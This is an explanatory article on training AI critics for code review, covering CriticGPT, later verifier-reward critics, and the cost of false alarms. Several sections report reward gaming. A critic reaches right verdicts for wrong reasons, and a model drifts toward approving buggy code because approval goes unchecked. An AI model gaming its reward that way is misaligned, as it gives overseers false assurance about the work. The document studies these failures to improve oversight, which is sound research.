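# ChatGPT's version:  [["x"], [], []]
# edited version:     [["x"], ["x"], ["x"]]
```

The contractor also wrote an explanation of the bug, as if they had caught it in code review. In this example, they explained that the line creates several references to the same list, so "If you edit any element, all lists will be mutated." This is slightly too broad, since replacing an entry with `rows[0] = ["x"]` changes only that entry, but it identifies the bug well enough.

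Before submitting the edited code, the contractor ran a critic on it. If the critic spotted the bug, the contractor had to try a trickier one. In the illustration, the critic misses the bug and comments instead that the name "n_lists" is not very descriptive, so the contractor can submit the code.

Contractors were supposed to write bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts, so a bug it caught twice could still qualify. The team did not enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder for both critics and researchers to find. The team replaced the critic twice during the work, so contractors wrote many of the bugs with ChatGPT as the critic and many others with an early CriticGPT.

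### From rankings to a trained critic

The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the edited program, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did, but they occasionally found a model's critique more helpful or more comprehensive.

McAleese and colleagues give the size of the training set only in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Dividing the totals by the average lengths gives roughly 7,300 edited programs with about three model critiques each, and 5,700 unedited programs with about four. The edited programs make up a little over half of the total, though the team says the large majority of its data came from tampering.

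The team trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and also trained it on ordinary comparisons of ChatGPT answers to make it as accurate as possible. The critic then wrote critiques, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the critic to make high-scoring critiques more likely. CriticGPT started from the same pre-trained model as ChatGPT, but its later training used less computing power. The finished system also searches among 28 candidate critiques for each answer, which lets its operators trade precision against recall.

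### Why the bugs had to be known

Once contractors know what is wrong with a program, they can quickly see whether a critique mentions it. Without that knowledge, they have to check every claim, however obscure, and notice any serious problem that all the critiques missed. The style of the critiques can then sway the ranking. Many ordinary answers have no severe bug, so comparing critiques of them teaches the critic little about finding severe bugs.

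Trębacz, who worked on both CriticGPT and OpenAI's later code reviewer, said that even very experienced engineers struggle to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. Trębacz also recalled dismissing comments on familiar code and then finding, after an hour's work, that the reviewer had been right.

The contractors agreed more often on whether a critique had caught the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or reported a hallucinated bug. When two contractors chose the better of two critiques, they often disagreed if the program was a low-rated ChatGPT answer with no bug description. They agreed considerably more often if the program had an inserted bug and a description of it. Some of this difference may come from the programs, because nobody had selected the low-rated answers for having a clear, well-described flaw.

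McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on unedited programs. These critics did far worse on inserted bugs, unsurprisingly, since they had never trained on any. But they also did far worse on detected bugs, which are errors that ChatGPT made by itself and a human rater caught. The team suspects that disagreements among contractors made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out the edited programs probably also made the training set much smaller, which could explain part of the drop. The reported drop was severe, but GPT-4 graded this comparison in place of people, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

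### What the raters measured

Suppose one critique correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, while another makes two trivial remarks, both true. The first contains an error and is probably more useful. To separate these qualities, contractors answered several questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Measure | What the contractor judged |
|---|---|
| Reference bug caught | Whether the critique pointed out the particular bug in the description |
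| Comprehensiveness | Whether it missed any clear and severe problem |
| Nitpick | Whether it contained at least one nitpick |
| Hallucinated bug | Whether it reported at least one problem that did not exist |
| Overall rating | How good it was relative to the other critiques on display |

Contractors also recorded on the form how concise the critique was. McAleese and colleagues told them to give high overall ratings to accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks.

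Catching the reference bug and being comprehensive are similar to recall. The questions about nitpicks and hallucinated bugs relate to precision, but they apply to the whole critique, so one false comment among six counts the same as six false comments. A long critique can therefore score badly on these questions even if most of its comments are true.

Contractors compared four critiques side by side without knowing who had written them. Their ratings were more consistent within such a comparison than across different programs, so the team mainly reports how often critiques from one source beat those from another. It also converts these win rates to Elo scores, which are used in chess and apply the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

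Newer tests of code reviewers still use known bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) has 174 code changes, each with one known defect, and measures how often at least one of a reviewer's comments identifies that defect. Because a change may contain other, unlabeled problems, the benchmark also reports a usefulness rate that credits valid comments on other matters. A language model grades the comments.

### Inserted bugs and detected bugs

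McAleese and colleagues tested critics on two sets of programs. One contained some of the tampered programs, kept out of training. The other contained ordinary ChatGPT answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. For both sets, the contractors who rated critiques saw the original description of the bug.

Inserted bugs were more severe on average than detected bugs and harder for people to catch. Detected bugs are more natural because a model made them, but easier to catch because someone had already noticed them. Neither set contains the errors that a model makes by itself and people overlook, which are the ones evaluators most need a critic to find.

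This difference affected what CriticGPT learned. Without the search, it left out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and on detected bugs it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT simply asked for a critique. The team attributes this partly to CriticGPT being more cautious and partly to ChatGPT having had more training. When the researchers gave a retrained version of ChatGPT an amount of training closer to CriticGPT's, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on detected bugs. Training on inserted bugs therefore helped CriticGPT find natural ones, though less than its results on inserted bugs alone would suggest.

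### CriticGPT against unassisted contractors

The people in the comparison were contractors from the ChatGPT pool, who reported a median of five years' Python experience. They spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks. They declined only 4% of tasks, mostly because the task was broken or not in English. Contractors from the same pool rated the critiques, but nobody rated their own.

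On detected bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the contractor's in 62.8% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues give a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1%; the more usual 95% interval would be about 58% to 67%. (The 63% figure in OpenAI's announcement is for CriticGPT against ChatGPT.) On inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than contractors did.

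The lead may be larger on inserted bugs partly because they are harder for people and partly because they closely resemble the ones CriticGPT trained on. But CriticGPT's training can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, also caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors aimed to choose bugs that a critic would sometimes miss, which should, if anything, have put the models at a disadvantage.

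A more serious reason to doubt the preference rates is that contractors from the same pool had ranked the critiques used to train CriticGPT, so the model had learned what they like, including any style that impresses them. The count of inserted bugs caught is better evidence, because raters only had to judge whether a critique described a bug they already knew about.

McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews to find out why contractors did worse, and give three reasons, starting with the most important:

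1. Contractors made fewer comments when they had no help from a model.
2. Some tasks required knowledge that they lacked.
3. Some of the inserted bugs were simply hard to find.

This order is the team's judgment from reading reviews, and no experiment measured how much each reason contributed. If it is right, the contractors' shorter reviews explain more of the shortfall than their lack of knowledge does. A critique with more claims is more likely to include the bug, so contractors might have caught more bugs by writing longer reviews. Their lack of knowledge matters more for the question of expertise, since a critic could supply what they are missing.

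### What the training was worth

Larger models also catch more bugs without any training as critics. To compare the effects of size and training, McAleese and colleagues trained smaller models from the GPT-4 family as critics, then measured how often these critics and ordinary ChatGPT models of the same sizes missed an inserted bug. By extending the ChatGPT trend beyond GPT-4, they estimated that a ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT used without the search.

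They call this a naive extrapolation, and it applies only to inserted bugs, where CriticGPT's training gave it an advantage. The saving would probably be much smaller on detected bugs, because CriticGPT without the search was sometimes less comprehensive than ChatGPT on them. Even a much smaller multiple could save a lot of computing power, since pre-training uses so much of it.

CriticGPT did not become a product for developers. In 2025 Trębacz and colleagues wrote that it had shaped their methods but was built for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Special training still helped stronger models. GPT-5 reviewed code better with access to the whole codebase than without it, and training in code review improved the results further.

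### Rewards that a computer can check

Collecting critiques and rankings for CriticGPT took several months. Since then, many researchers have trained critics with rewards from tests or known answers, so people don't have to rate each critique.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, reward a critique for what happens after another model reads it. That model revises the program, and the critique earns 1 if the new version passes all of its unit tests (small automatic checks of the program's output) and 0 if it doesn't. The critic writes several critiques of the same program, and training compares their rewards. Each critique $i$ gets the value

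$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two out of eight critiques lead to a passing program, those two get about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Training makes the first kind more likely and the second less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that program. This algorithm, GRPO, has become a common choice for training critics.

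Qwen2.5-Coder, the model that wrote the programs, solved 7.88% of a set of hard programming problems by itself and 8.36% after criticizing its own work. One critique from the trained critic raised the share to 11.76%, and three rounds of critique and revision raised it to 15.15%. These are useful gains from a low starting point, but the critiques went to a model rather than a person. A critique could earn the reward by spelling out a better algorithm without making clear what was wrong with the old one, which would be less helpful to an evaluator who has to judge the answer. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a coder and a critic together on the results of running the code, which ties the critic even more closely to the model it helps.

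Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, trained a critic for mathematics with a simpler reward. The critic goes through a solution step by step and names the first wrong step, or reports that there is none. It earns 1 if that judgment matches the label and 0 otherwise. Before this stage, the critic was trained to imitate 4,500 long critiques written by a larger model. The larger model criticized each step, then either checked the step by another method or looked for mistakes in its first critique, and finally merged both rounds into one critique.

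Yang and colleagues measured the critic with an F1 score that is high only when the critic both locates the first error in flawed solutions and accepts correct ones. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.1. The score rose to 54.1 after imitation learning and to 67.1 after reinforcement learning on human labels, compared with 58.2 for GPT-4o.

They also tried labeling errors automatically. To test a step, they cut the solution off after it and had a model finish the problem several times. They labeled a step as the first error if every attempt from that step onwards failed, while more than half of the attempts from each earlier step succeeded. Training on these labels gave a score of 63.5, so automatic labels provided most of the benefit, although that training set was only about a third as large.

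### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

DeepCritic's reward did not cover the explanation, and one of the critiques that Yang and colleagues present as a success gets the mathematics wrong. The problem is to find the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. If the first integer is $x$, the sum is $4x + 12 = y^2$. One step in the solution is that $y-2$ and $y+2$ must both be divisible by 4. The critic wrongly rejects this step as "too strong" because $y$ supposedly only has to be even.

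But the claim is true. Since $x$ is even, $y^2$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 8, so $y$ must be twice an odd number, and both $y-2$ and $y+2$ are divisible by 4. The smallest sum is 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36, where $y = 6$, $y-2 = 4$ and $y+2 = 8$. The critique did not account for the requirement that $x$ be even. A strict marker might still object that the solution did not justify its claim, but the critic made a different objection, which was wrong. An evaluator who knew little mathematics would probably have found this long, careful critique convincing.

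Training can also reward the explanation. Shao and colleagues did this by adding a second model to check whether the problems in a critique of a proof were real. Mathematical experts supplied the first labels for both models, but in the last two rounds the models labeled new proofs themselves. The critic analysed each proof many times, and the second model repeatedly checked every analysis that reported a problem. A proof got a low score only if enough of the harshest analyses were each confirmed by a majority of the second model's checks, and a full score only if no analysis found a real problem. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In spot checks, the labels agreed well with expert judgments.

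Kong and colleagues use a method closer to CriticGPT's. They reward the critic according to how well its analysis of a proof agrees with an expert's, so the expert's notes serve much the same purpose as the description of an inserted bug. This makes the critic less likely to earn the reward by luck, but an expert has to write the notes.

### Critics that only choose or accept

Some recent models for checking code are closer to discriminators than to critics. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, gave models two to five programs for the same problem, only one of which passed all the tests. The model had to pick that program without running any of them. It earned 1 for the right choice and 0 for any other.

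| Model size (parameters) | Wrong programs pass at most half of the tests | Wrong programs pass 70% to 90% of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 49.6% | 40.7% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 53.1% |
| 14 billion | 88.0% | 66.8% |

Random guessing would be right about 32% of the time, so the smallest model did only a little better than chance when the wrong programs were nearly correct. Nearly correct programs are also the most likely to fool a person. The models had trained only on the easier comparisons, so a more varied training set might reduce the drop. But like a reward model, a model that only chooses a program gives an evaluator no explanation to check.

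In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on records of AI coding agents at work. The model writes an analysis and then predicts whether the agent completed its task, receiving a reward of +1 if the prediction matches the unit test results and −1 if it doesn't. Training it to imitate analyses by GPT-5.5 raised its accuracy from 57% to 66%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 78%.

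About 66% of the runs in the test were successful, so a model that approved everything would also have been right 66% of the time. The share of failed runs a model catches is therefore more informative than its overall accuracy. The original model recognized almost none of the failed runs. The final model recognized 64% of them and still accepted 85% of the successful ones. Hu and Chong have not yet studied whether the model's written analyses are coherent and based on evidence, so it is too early to say how much they would help a person.

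### When the tests miss the bug

Tests can prove that a program is wrong, but a program can pass them all and still have a bug. A critic that calls such a program correct gets the reward anyway. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied how this affects a model during training.

They made the buggy programs automatically, by changing one place in a correct program. One example changes `(n - 1) * d` to `(n - 2) * d` in a function that finds a term of an arithmetic progression. The model can answer either that the program is correct or that it is buggy, and if it answers "buggy" it must give an input on which the program fails. In the example, one such input is a start of 1, the fifth term and a difference of 2, for which the correct program returns 9 and the altered one returns 7. The model's reward is $r$ for a failing input that the computer confirms and $b$ for the answer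 "correct". The computer does not check the answer "correct", so in effect every buggy program is treated as one that passed its tests.

If the model finds a valid failing input in a share $p$ of its attempts, trying earns $p \times r$ on average. Calling the program correct always earns $b$. As a first approximation, the model will therefore keep looking for bugs only if

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

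One of their code models started with $p = 0.735$. With equal rewards, an attempt to expose a bug would earn 0.735 on average, while approving the program would earn a guaranteed 1, so training would favour approval. For training to favour exposing bugs instead, the reward for a confirmed bug has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for approval. No run that started above this threshold ended with the model approving nearly all the buggy programs. Some runs that started slightly below it also avoided this outcome, because the model became better at finding failing inputs before it stopped trying.

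A very large reward for finding bugs made the models worse at recognizing correct programs. When $pr/b$ was 2, both code models still recognized them about as often as before training. When it was 3, they recognized only 45% and 52% of them. The models were small and the bugs were simple, so the exact limits may not apply elsewhere. The setup also suggests a safeguard, since an evaluator can run a failing input and see the bug without trusting the critic's explanation.

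Automatically inserted bugs may also be too artificial. McAleese and colleagues proposed that models learn to insert bugs, hoping these would resemble real model errors more closely than bugs written by people. Researchers have since tried this when training models to repair code. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) found that with a simple prompt, the inserted bugs degenerated into superficial one-line changes that taught the repairing model little. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), the bugs became less realistic when rewards came only from unit tests, so the researchers tied the bugs to examples from reference collections. Contractors are slow and expensive, but a model that replaces them evidently needs some guidance about what a realistic bug looks like.

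False alarms matter less when no person reads the critique. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive checker when its output only serves to train another model, and that checker can also use extra information about the task's requirements. They train a separate reviewer for developers and prioritize precision, because developers will stop using a tool that wastes their time.

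## False bugs and nitpicks and what they cost

Hallucinated bugs waste an evaluator's time on problems that don't exist, and nitpicks waste it on real problems that are hardly worth knowing about. A hallucinated bug can also lead someone to reject a sound answer or break working code. But a critique model that reports only near-certain problems will miss real flaws, so whoever runs it has to decide how many false bugs and nitpicks are acceptable.

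### Telling them apart

False bugs can be hard to tell from nitpicks because one comment often makes several claims, and some of them are right only if the user wanted something the question doesn't mention. The three critiques that McAleese and colleagues print in full show this difficulty.

CriticGPT's critique of the "/safedir" function followed its useful comment with a complaint that opening files only for reading "ignores potential use-cases needing write". That is true, but the user had asked for a File object and said nothing about writing. The comment also suggests that opening files this way could create vulnerabilities, which is close to the opposite of the truth, because read-only access is safer. A rater could reasonably call this comment a nitpick, a hallucinated bug or both.

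CriticGPT also objected that the function prints error messages, which could expose sensitive details. This matters if strangers can see the program's output and hardly matters if someone runs it on their own computer. The printed version of the code has a further twist:

```python
print(f"An error occurred: e")
```

This line prints only the letter "e", which reveals nothing. It would print the error only if the `e` were in braces, which may have been lost in typesetting. The comment overstates a risk if the braces were lost, and is false otherwise.

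Another sample has functions to encrypt and decrypt "a given string". One of CriticGPT's comments was that the code has no error handling for a message that isn't a string, which matters only if someone ignores the terms of the task. Another was that the decryption function returns raw bytes without converting them back to text. This is a real flaw, because a user who encrypts "hello" and then decrypts it gets `b"hello"`, which Python does not treat as equal to the original. The comments are similar in tone, so a reader who dismissed the first as pedantic might easily dismiss the second too.

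The critique about the pycryptodome library is the one with at least one hallucinated bug. Its doubtful comment correctly warns that the name "Crypto" could clash with an older library, but wrongly treats "Cryptodome" as pycryptodome's preferred name. That name belongs to a separate package, pycryptodomex, so a programmer who followed the advice and changed only the import line would get an error.

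Newer reviewers produce similar cases. *CR-Bench-v2* includes a comment on code from Django, a web framework, warning of a compatibility risk "if this branch is intended to support Python <2.7". The comment is correct about the syntax, but the risk exists only if the branch is meant to support those versions. Its published label is "noise".

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, sorted 470 discussions in which developers had replied to an AI review comment without marking it as resolved. In 112 of them, the developer explained that the code was intentional. For example, one AI reviewer flagged an alert for taking too long to disappear, and the developer replied that this was intended. Developers rejected another 67 comments as incorrect and dismissed only 11 as low-value.

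A comment that flags intentional behaviour as a problem can describe the code accurately and still be wrong. Such a comment should probably count as a hallucinated bug, since the code has no flaw, but a rater who doesn't know what the developer intended can't apply that rule.

These cases help explain why McAleese and colleagues' contractors agreed less about nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than about whether a critique had caught a known bug. The disagreements remained even though the contractors had to explain their ratings and more experienced reviewers checked a random sample of their work (14% of the median contractor's tasks).

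### Why longer critiques catch more and invent more

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Some of this is just arithmetic. Suppose each comment has a probability $q$ of describing the bug and a probability $f$ of being false, independently of the others. For a critique with $n$ comments,

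$$P(\text{catches the bug}) = 1-(1-q)^n \qquad P(\text{at least one false comment}) = 1-(1-f)^n$$

With $q$ = 25% and $f$ = 20%, both probabilities rise quickly:

| Comments | Catches the bug | Contains a false comment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 36% |
| 4 | 68% | 59% |
| 8 | 90% | 83% |

In all three rows, an average of a fifth of the critic's comments are false. Real critics probably become less reliable as critiques get longer, because a critic that has to produce an eighth comment has usually made its best ones already.

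Asking a model to explain its verdict or propose a fix can also change the verdict. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) had six language models judge whether programs were correct. When the models gave only a verdict, they rejected 10.6% of the correct programs. This rose to 14.0% when they also had to explain the verdict, and to 16.0% when they had to propose a fix as well. They accepted about 1% of the flawed programs in all three cases, so the extra writing mostly added false alarms.

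The same experiment shows that false alarms are hard to count. Those figures come from programs whose labels the researchers had audited. Under an earlier study's scoring of the original benchmark, the false rejection rates were 41.9% for verdicts alone and 60.7% with explanations and fixes. Even after the audit, many of the rejections counted as false were of programs that really were defective. In a further check on correct programs, the rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. Label errors explained much of the apparent false rejection, but asking for explanations and fixes still made false rejections more common.

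### Force Sampling Beam Search

CriticGPT's operators could adjust the length of its critiques with a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It relies on the format of the critiques, in which each comment follows a highlight, a passage quoted from the answer. McAleese and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Start the critique with the characters that open a highlight, so that the critic has to quote a passage and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
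2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the end marker from each of these two, along with the last paragraph if it contains no highlight. Open a new highlight and sample four continuations of each.
4. Keep the best two again and continue in this way until there have been four rounds.
5. Choose one critique from all the candidates of all four rounds.

The first round produces 4 candidates and each of the other three produces 2 × 4 = 8, for a total of

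$$4 \times (2 \times 3 + 1) = 28$$

The removal in step 3 gets rid of closing remarks such as "These issues must be addressed for a more secure and robust implementation", which would otherwise end up in the middle of the critique. The final choice in step 5 is the candidate with the highest value of

$$\text{reward score} + \text{length modifier} \times \text{number of highlights}$$

Suppose the search has come down to a short critique with two highlights and a reward score of 1.8, and a long one with five highlights and a score of 1.2:

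| Length modifier | Short critique | Long critique | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.0 | 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 | Short |
| 0.3 | 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4 | 1.2 + 1.5 = 2.7 | Long |

The choice changes at a modifier of 0.2, where the three extra highlights exactly offset the lower reward score. The modifier affects only the last step, so operators can change it without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues used four settings, at which CriticGPT averaged two, three, four and five highlights. Their main results use the setting that averaged four.

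On detected bugs, the search made CriticGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but the settings with more highlights also led to more spurious claims. When the researchers used the same search and reward model with ordinary ChatGPT, its critiques improved too but never became as precise as CriticGPT's, so selecting good critiques did not fully replace training the critic.

The reward model used in the search can give a high score to a false comment that contractors would have believed. Every candidate in the search also contains at least one highlight, even if the answer has no flaws. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs was still quite high, and much higher than in critiques that contractors wrote alone.

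They also did not know which setting was best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect data and train a separate model for each setting, which was too expensive.

### What a comment is worth

Trębacz and colleagues express the trade-off as the expected value of showing a comment to a developer:

$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the comment is correct, and $S$ is the loss that a correct comment prevents. $V$ is the effort the reader spends checking the comment, whether or not it is correct. $F$ is any further damage from a false comment, such as an argument about it or an unnecessary change to the code.

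Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking takes 10 and a false alarm costs another 15. If 80% of comments are correct, the average comment is worth

$$0.8 \times 60 - 10 - 0.2 \times 15 = 35 \text{ minutes}$$

If only 20% are correct, the critic is worth 12 − 10 − 12 = −10 minutes, and developers would be better off without it. The critic breaks even at a precision of one third, where $60p - 10 - 15(1-p) = 0$.

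A nitpick that saves 5 minutes but takes 10 to check loses 5 minutes even when it is certain to be correct. If checking took 1 minute, the nitpick would still have to be correct more than 80% of the time to be worth showing, assuming false alarms do as much harm as before. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook, which may not be worth pointing out.

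A critic's average precision can be above break-even even when some of its comments aren't worth showing. Suppose a critique has five comments with a 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% chance of being correct. The average is 50%, well above break-even, and with the original figures the whole critique is worth 62.5 minutes. But the last two comments each have a negative value, and leaving them out raises the total to 82.5 minutes. This only works if the critic's confidence reliably predicts which comments are correct.

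The value of a critic's comments also depends on the reader. If a beginner needs 40 minutes to check a comment that an expert can check in 10, a critic with 80% precision saves the beginner only 5 minutes per comment. But a correct comment may save more time for a beginner, who might never have found the flaw alone.

The figures in these examples are invented, but *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports real ones from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Its developers spent an average of 10 to 20 minutes checking each alarm from a static analyzer, a conventional tool that scans code without running it. Of the 433 alarms in the study, 328 were false. Checking all 433 at that rate would take 72 to 144 hours, or roughly 41 to 82 minutes for each real bug.

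An hour of checking is worth spending if it prevents a serious failure in a large advertising system, but hard to justify if the bug would have been obvious the first time someone ran the code. Language models could reduce the time spent checking. The best methods in the study, which combined a language model with static analysis, removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real bugs.

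When a critic is used only to train another model, nobody has to check its complaints, and a false alarm is just one misleading reward among many. Suppose an over-sensitive checker approves 70% of correct programs and 5% of buggy ones. Correct programs still earn far more reward on average, so training pushes the model toward writing correct programs. The gap between the two approval rates is 65 percentage points, compared with 50 for a lenient checker that approves every correct program and half of the buggy ones.

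This reasoning assumes the false alarms are fairly random. If the checker consistently flags something harmless, the model learns to avoid it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to pass its checker may become overly cautious or write in a stylized way that frustrates users.

CriticGPT's critiques were meant to improve training data, but contractors would read them first, so false comments would waste their time and could mislead them. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may introduce new biases into people's ratings, and that consistent biases could make the trained model worse.

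### How noisy current reviewers are

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, tried to measure both the bugs that AI reviewers find and the noise they produce. They started from bugs that had later been fixed in real open-source projects and traced each one back to the code change that introduced it. An AI reviewer then examined the original change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each of the reviewer's comments with a description of the bug and gave it one of three labels:

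- "Bug hit" means that the comment identifies the known bug.
- "Valid suggestion" means that it makes a sound point about something else, including style.
- "Noise" means that it is wrong, irrelevant or insignificant.

These labels don't separate hallucinated bugs from nitpicks. The noise label covers both hallucinated bugs and the most trivial nitpicks, while many other nitpicks probably count as valid suggestions.

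When GPT-5.2 reviewed each of 174 changes once, it caught 27% of the known bugs, and 16% of its comments were noise. When it then reread its work to look for missed bugs, a method called Reflexion, it caught 33%, but noise rose to 34%. Reflexion raised the share of bugs caught by the smaller GPT-5-mini from 18% to 28% and doubled its noise from 26% to 52%. These results appeared to show clearly that pressing a reviewer to find more bugs makes it invent more.

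*CR-Bench-v2*, the same team's November 2026 follow-up, found the opposite effect on noise. With the same models and judge, Reflexion again caught more bugs, but noise fell from 18% to 11% for GPT-5.2 and from 25% to 22% for GPT-5-mini. The reason for the reversal is unclear. A model rereading its review can remove bad comments as well as add them, so the result may depend heavily on the exact instructions.

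*CR-Bench-v2* also gives good reason to distrust any single noise rate. Three language models judged the same set of comments that GPT-5.2 had written with Reflexion, each using three versions of the judging instructions. The table shows the share of comments they labeled as noise:

| Judge | Balanced instructions | Strict instructions | Lenient instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5% | 49.3% | 47.3% |
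| GPT-5.4 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19.6% | 49.0% | 56.2% |

Strangely, the lenient instructions led the judge to label far more comments as noise than the balanced ones did. This is probably because only the balanced instructions reserve that label for comments that really feel annoying or unhelpful.

People also had trouble labeling the comments. Two software engineers and a technical director labeled 60 of them, and pairs of labelers agreed on 48% to 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 72%. The judges are more useful for comparing reviewers than for deciding how noisy a single reviewer is. For example, every judge rated GPT-5.2 less noisy than GPT-5-mini, though the judges disagreed widely about how noisy each was.

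A reviewer with low noise can still be unhelpful. Google's Gemini Code Assist averaged 22% noise across the three judges but caught only 8% of the known bugs. A reviewer can keep its noise down by making safe suggestions about minor matters.

Other measurements have similar problems. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) reports hallucination rates from 19% for GPT-4o to 42% for a Llama model, but these models are old. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) measures how many planted errors AI reviewers find in research papers. When a reviewer criticized an unaltered passage, though, only an expert could have told whether it had invented the problem or found a real mistake in the original paper. GPT-5.2 is also well behind the best current models, and it could not run code in these tests, so today's reviewers may be less noisy.

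### What false alarms do to attention and trust

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the relevant questions, the share who reported encountering each problem at least half the time was 42% for nitpicking AI comments, 35% for inaccurate ones, and 28% for AI feedback that was difficult or time-consuming to verify.

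Even so, only 4% mostly ignored AI comments, and 68% thought AI had made their reviewing faster, compared with 11% who thought it had made it slower. These are developers' impressions, not measured times, but they suggest that people will put up with a fair number of unhelpful comments if enough of the others help. One developer in the interviews described a more serious harm, where people change the code to follow comments that seem plausible but make no sense, and introduce new problems.

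False reports become hard to tolerate when they are nearly all a project receives. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the software project curl permanently closed its rewards programme for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. Using the invented figures from the worked example, a report with a 5% chance of being right would waste about 21 minutes on average.

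The same paper shows that having other models check a report is not always enough to catch a false bug. More than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a report of a nonexistent vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL, even though some had been assigned to argue against it. A single practical test did more to expose the mistake than all the agents' arguments.

Older tools also produced false positives. More than two thirds of the papers reviewed in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) described them as a recurring problem for developers, and some linked the time wasted on them to lower trust in the tool.

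*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites several studies of automation in which false alarms harmed people's performance and trust more than misses did. Most of these studies used difficult detection tasks. In a study where both kinds of mistake were easy to see, they affected trust about equally, so false alarms may seem worse partly because people notice them more. In another experiment, an AI system missed a fault and also highlighted an area with nothing wrong. Together, the two mistakes did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. A critique that overlooks the real bug and invents another one could mislead an evaluator in the same way.

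*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found in four experiments that people adjusted to the quality of an AI adviser only when they learned the right answers afterwards. Without that feedback, an adviser that was always wrong was as persuasive as one that was always right.

The participants were not reviewing code, but the difference in feedback also matters for critique models. A developer who acts on a false comment may see a test fail and trust the next comment less. A contractor who rates answers for training may never learn which comments were false, so they could keep trusting a critic that is often wrong.

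## Critics that read a whole repository and run code

CriticGPT read one question and one short answer. It could not open other files or run the program, and McAleese and colleagues warned that this setup was closer to the ChatGPT of 2024 than to the coding agents they expected to follow. The tests also left out faults spread across a program, such as a change that looks harmless by itself but breaks something in another file.

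### What the rest of the repository adds

A repository holds all of a project's files. A developer who wants to change the project submits a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. Most early AI reviewers received only the diff, perhaps with a few surrounding lines.

Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, describes a program that must reject any quantity of zero or less. The check sits in a helper function, and a later change to the helper lets zero through again. In code, that change might look like this:

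```diff
 def check_quantity(n):
-    if n <= 0:
+    if n < 0:
         raise ValueError
```

Nothing in the diff is obviously wrong, since some programs should accept a quantity of zero. A reviewer with access to the repository can find out whether this one should:

1. It searches for code that calls the helper and finds `parse_quantity()`, whose documentation requires a positive number.
2. It forms a hypothesis, which is that `parse_quantity("0")` used to raise an error and now returns 0.
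3. It runs that call.
4. If the call returns 0, it reports the input and the result. If the call still raises an error, it drops the complaint.

OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes a reviewer that works in much this way. It compares the stated purpose of a change with the diff, follows dependencies through the codebase, and runs code and tests. (OpenAI has reused the name Codex for its current coding agent, which is unrelated to the old model in the study by Perry and colleagues.)

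CriticGPT's operators could get higher recall only by accepting more false claims. Access to the repository can improve both recall and precision, because a critic that searches the code can both find hidden faults and rule out mistaken suspicions. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when Trębacz and colleagues let it read the repository and execute code. With only the diff, it still made many important comments, but also many false ones.

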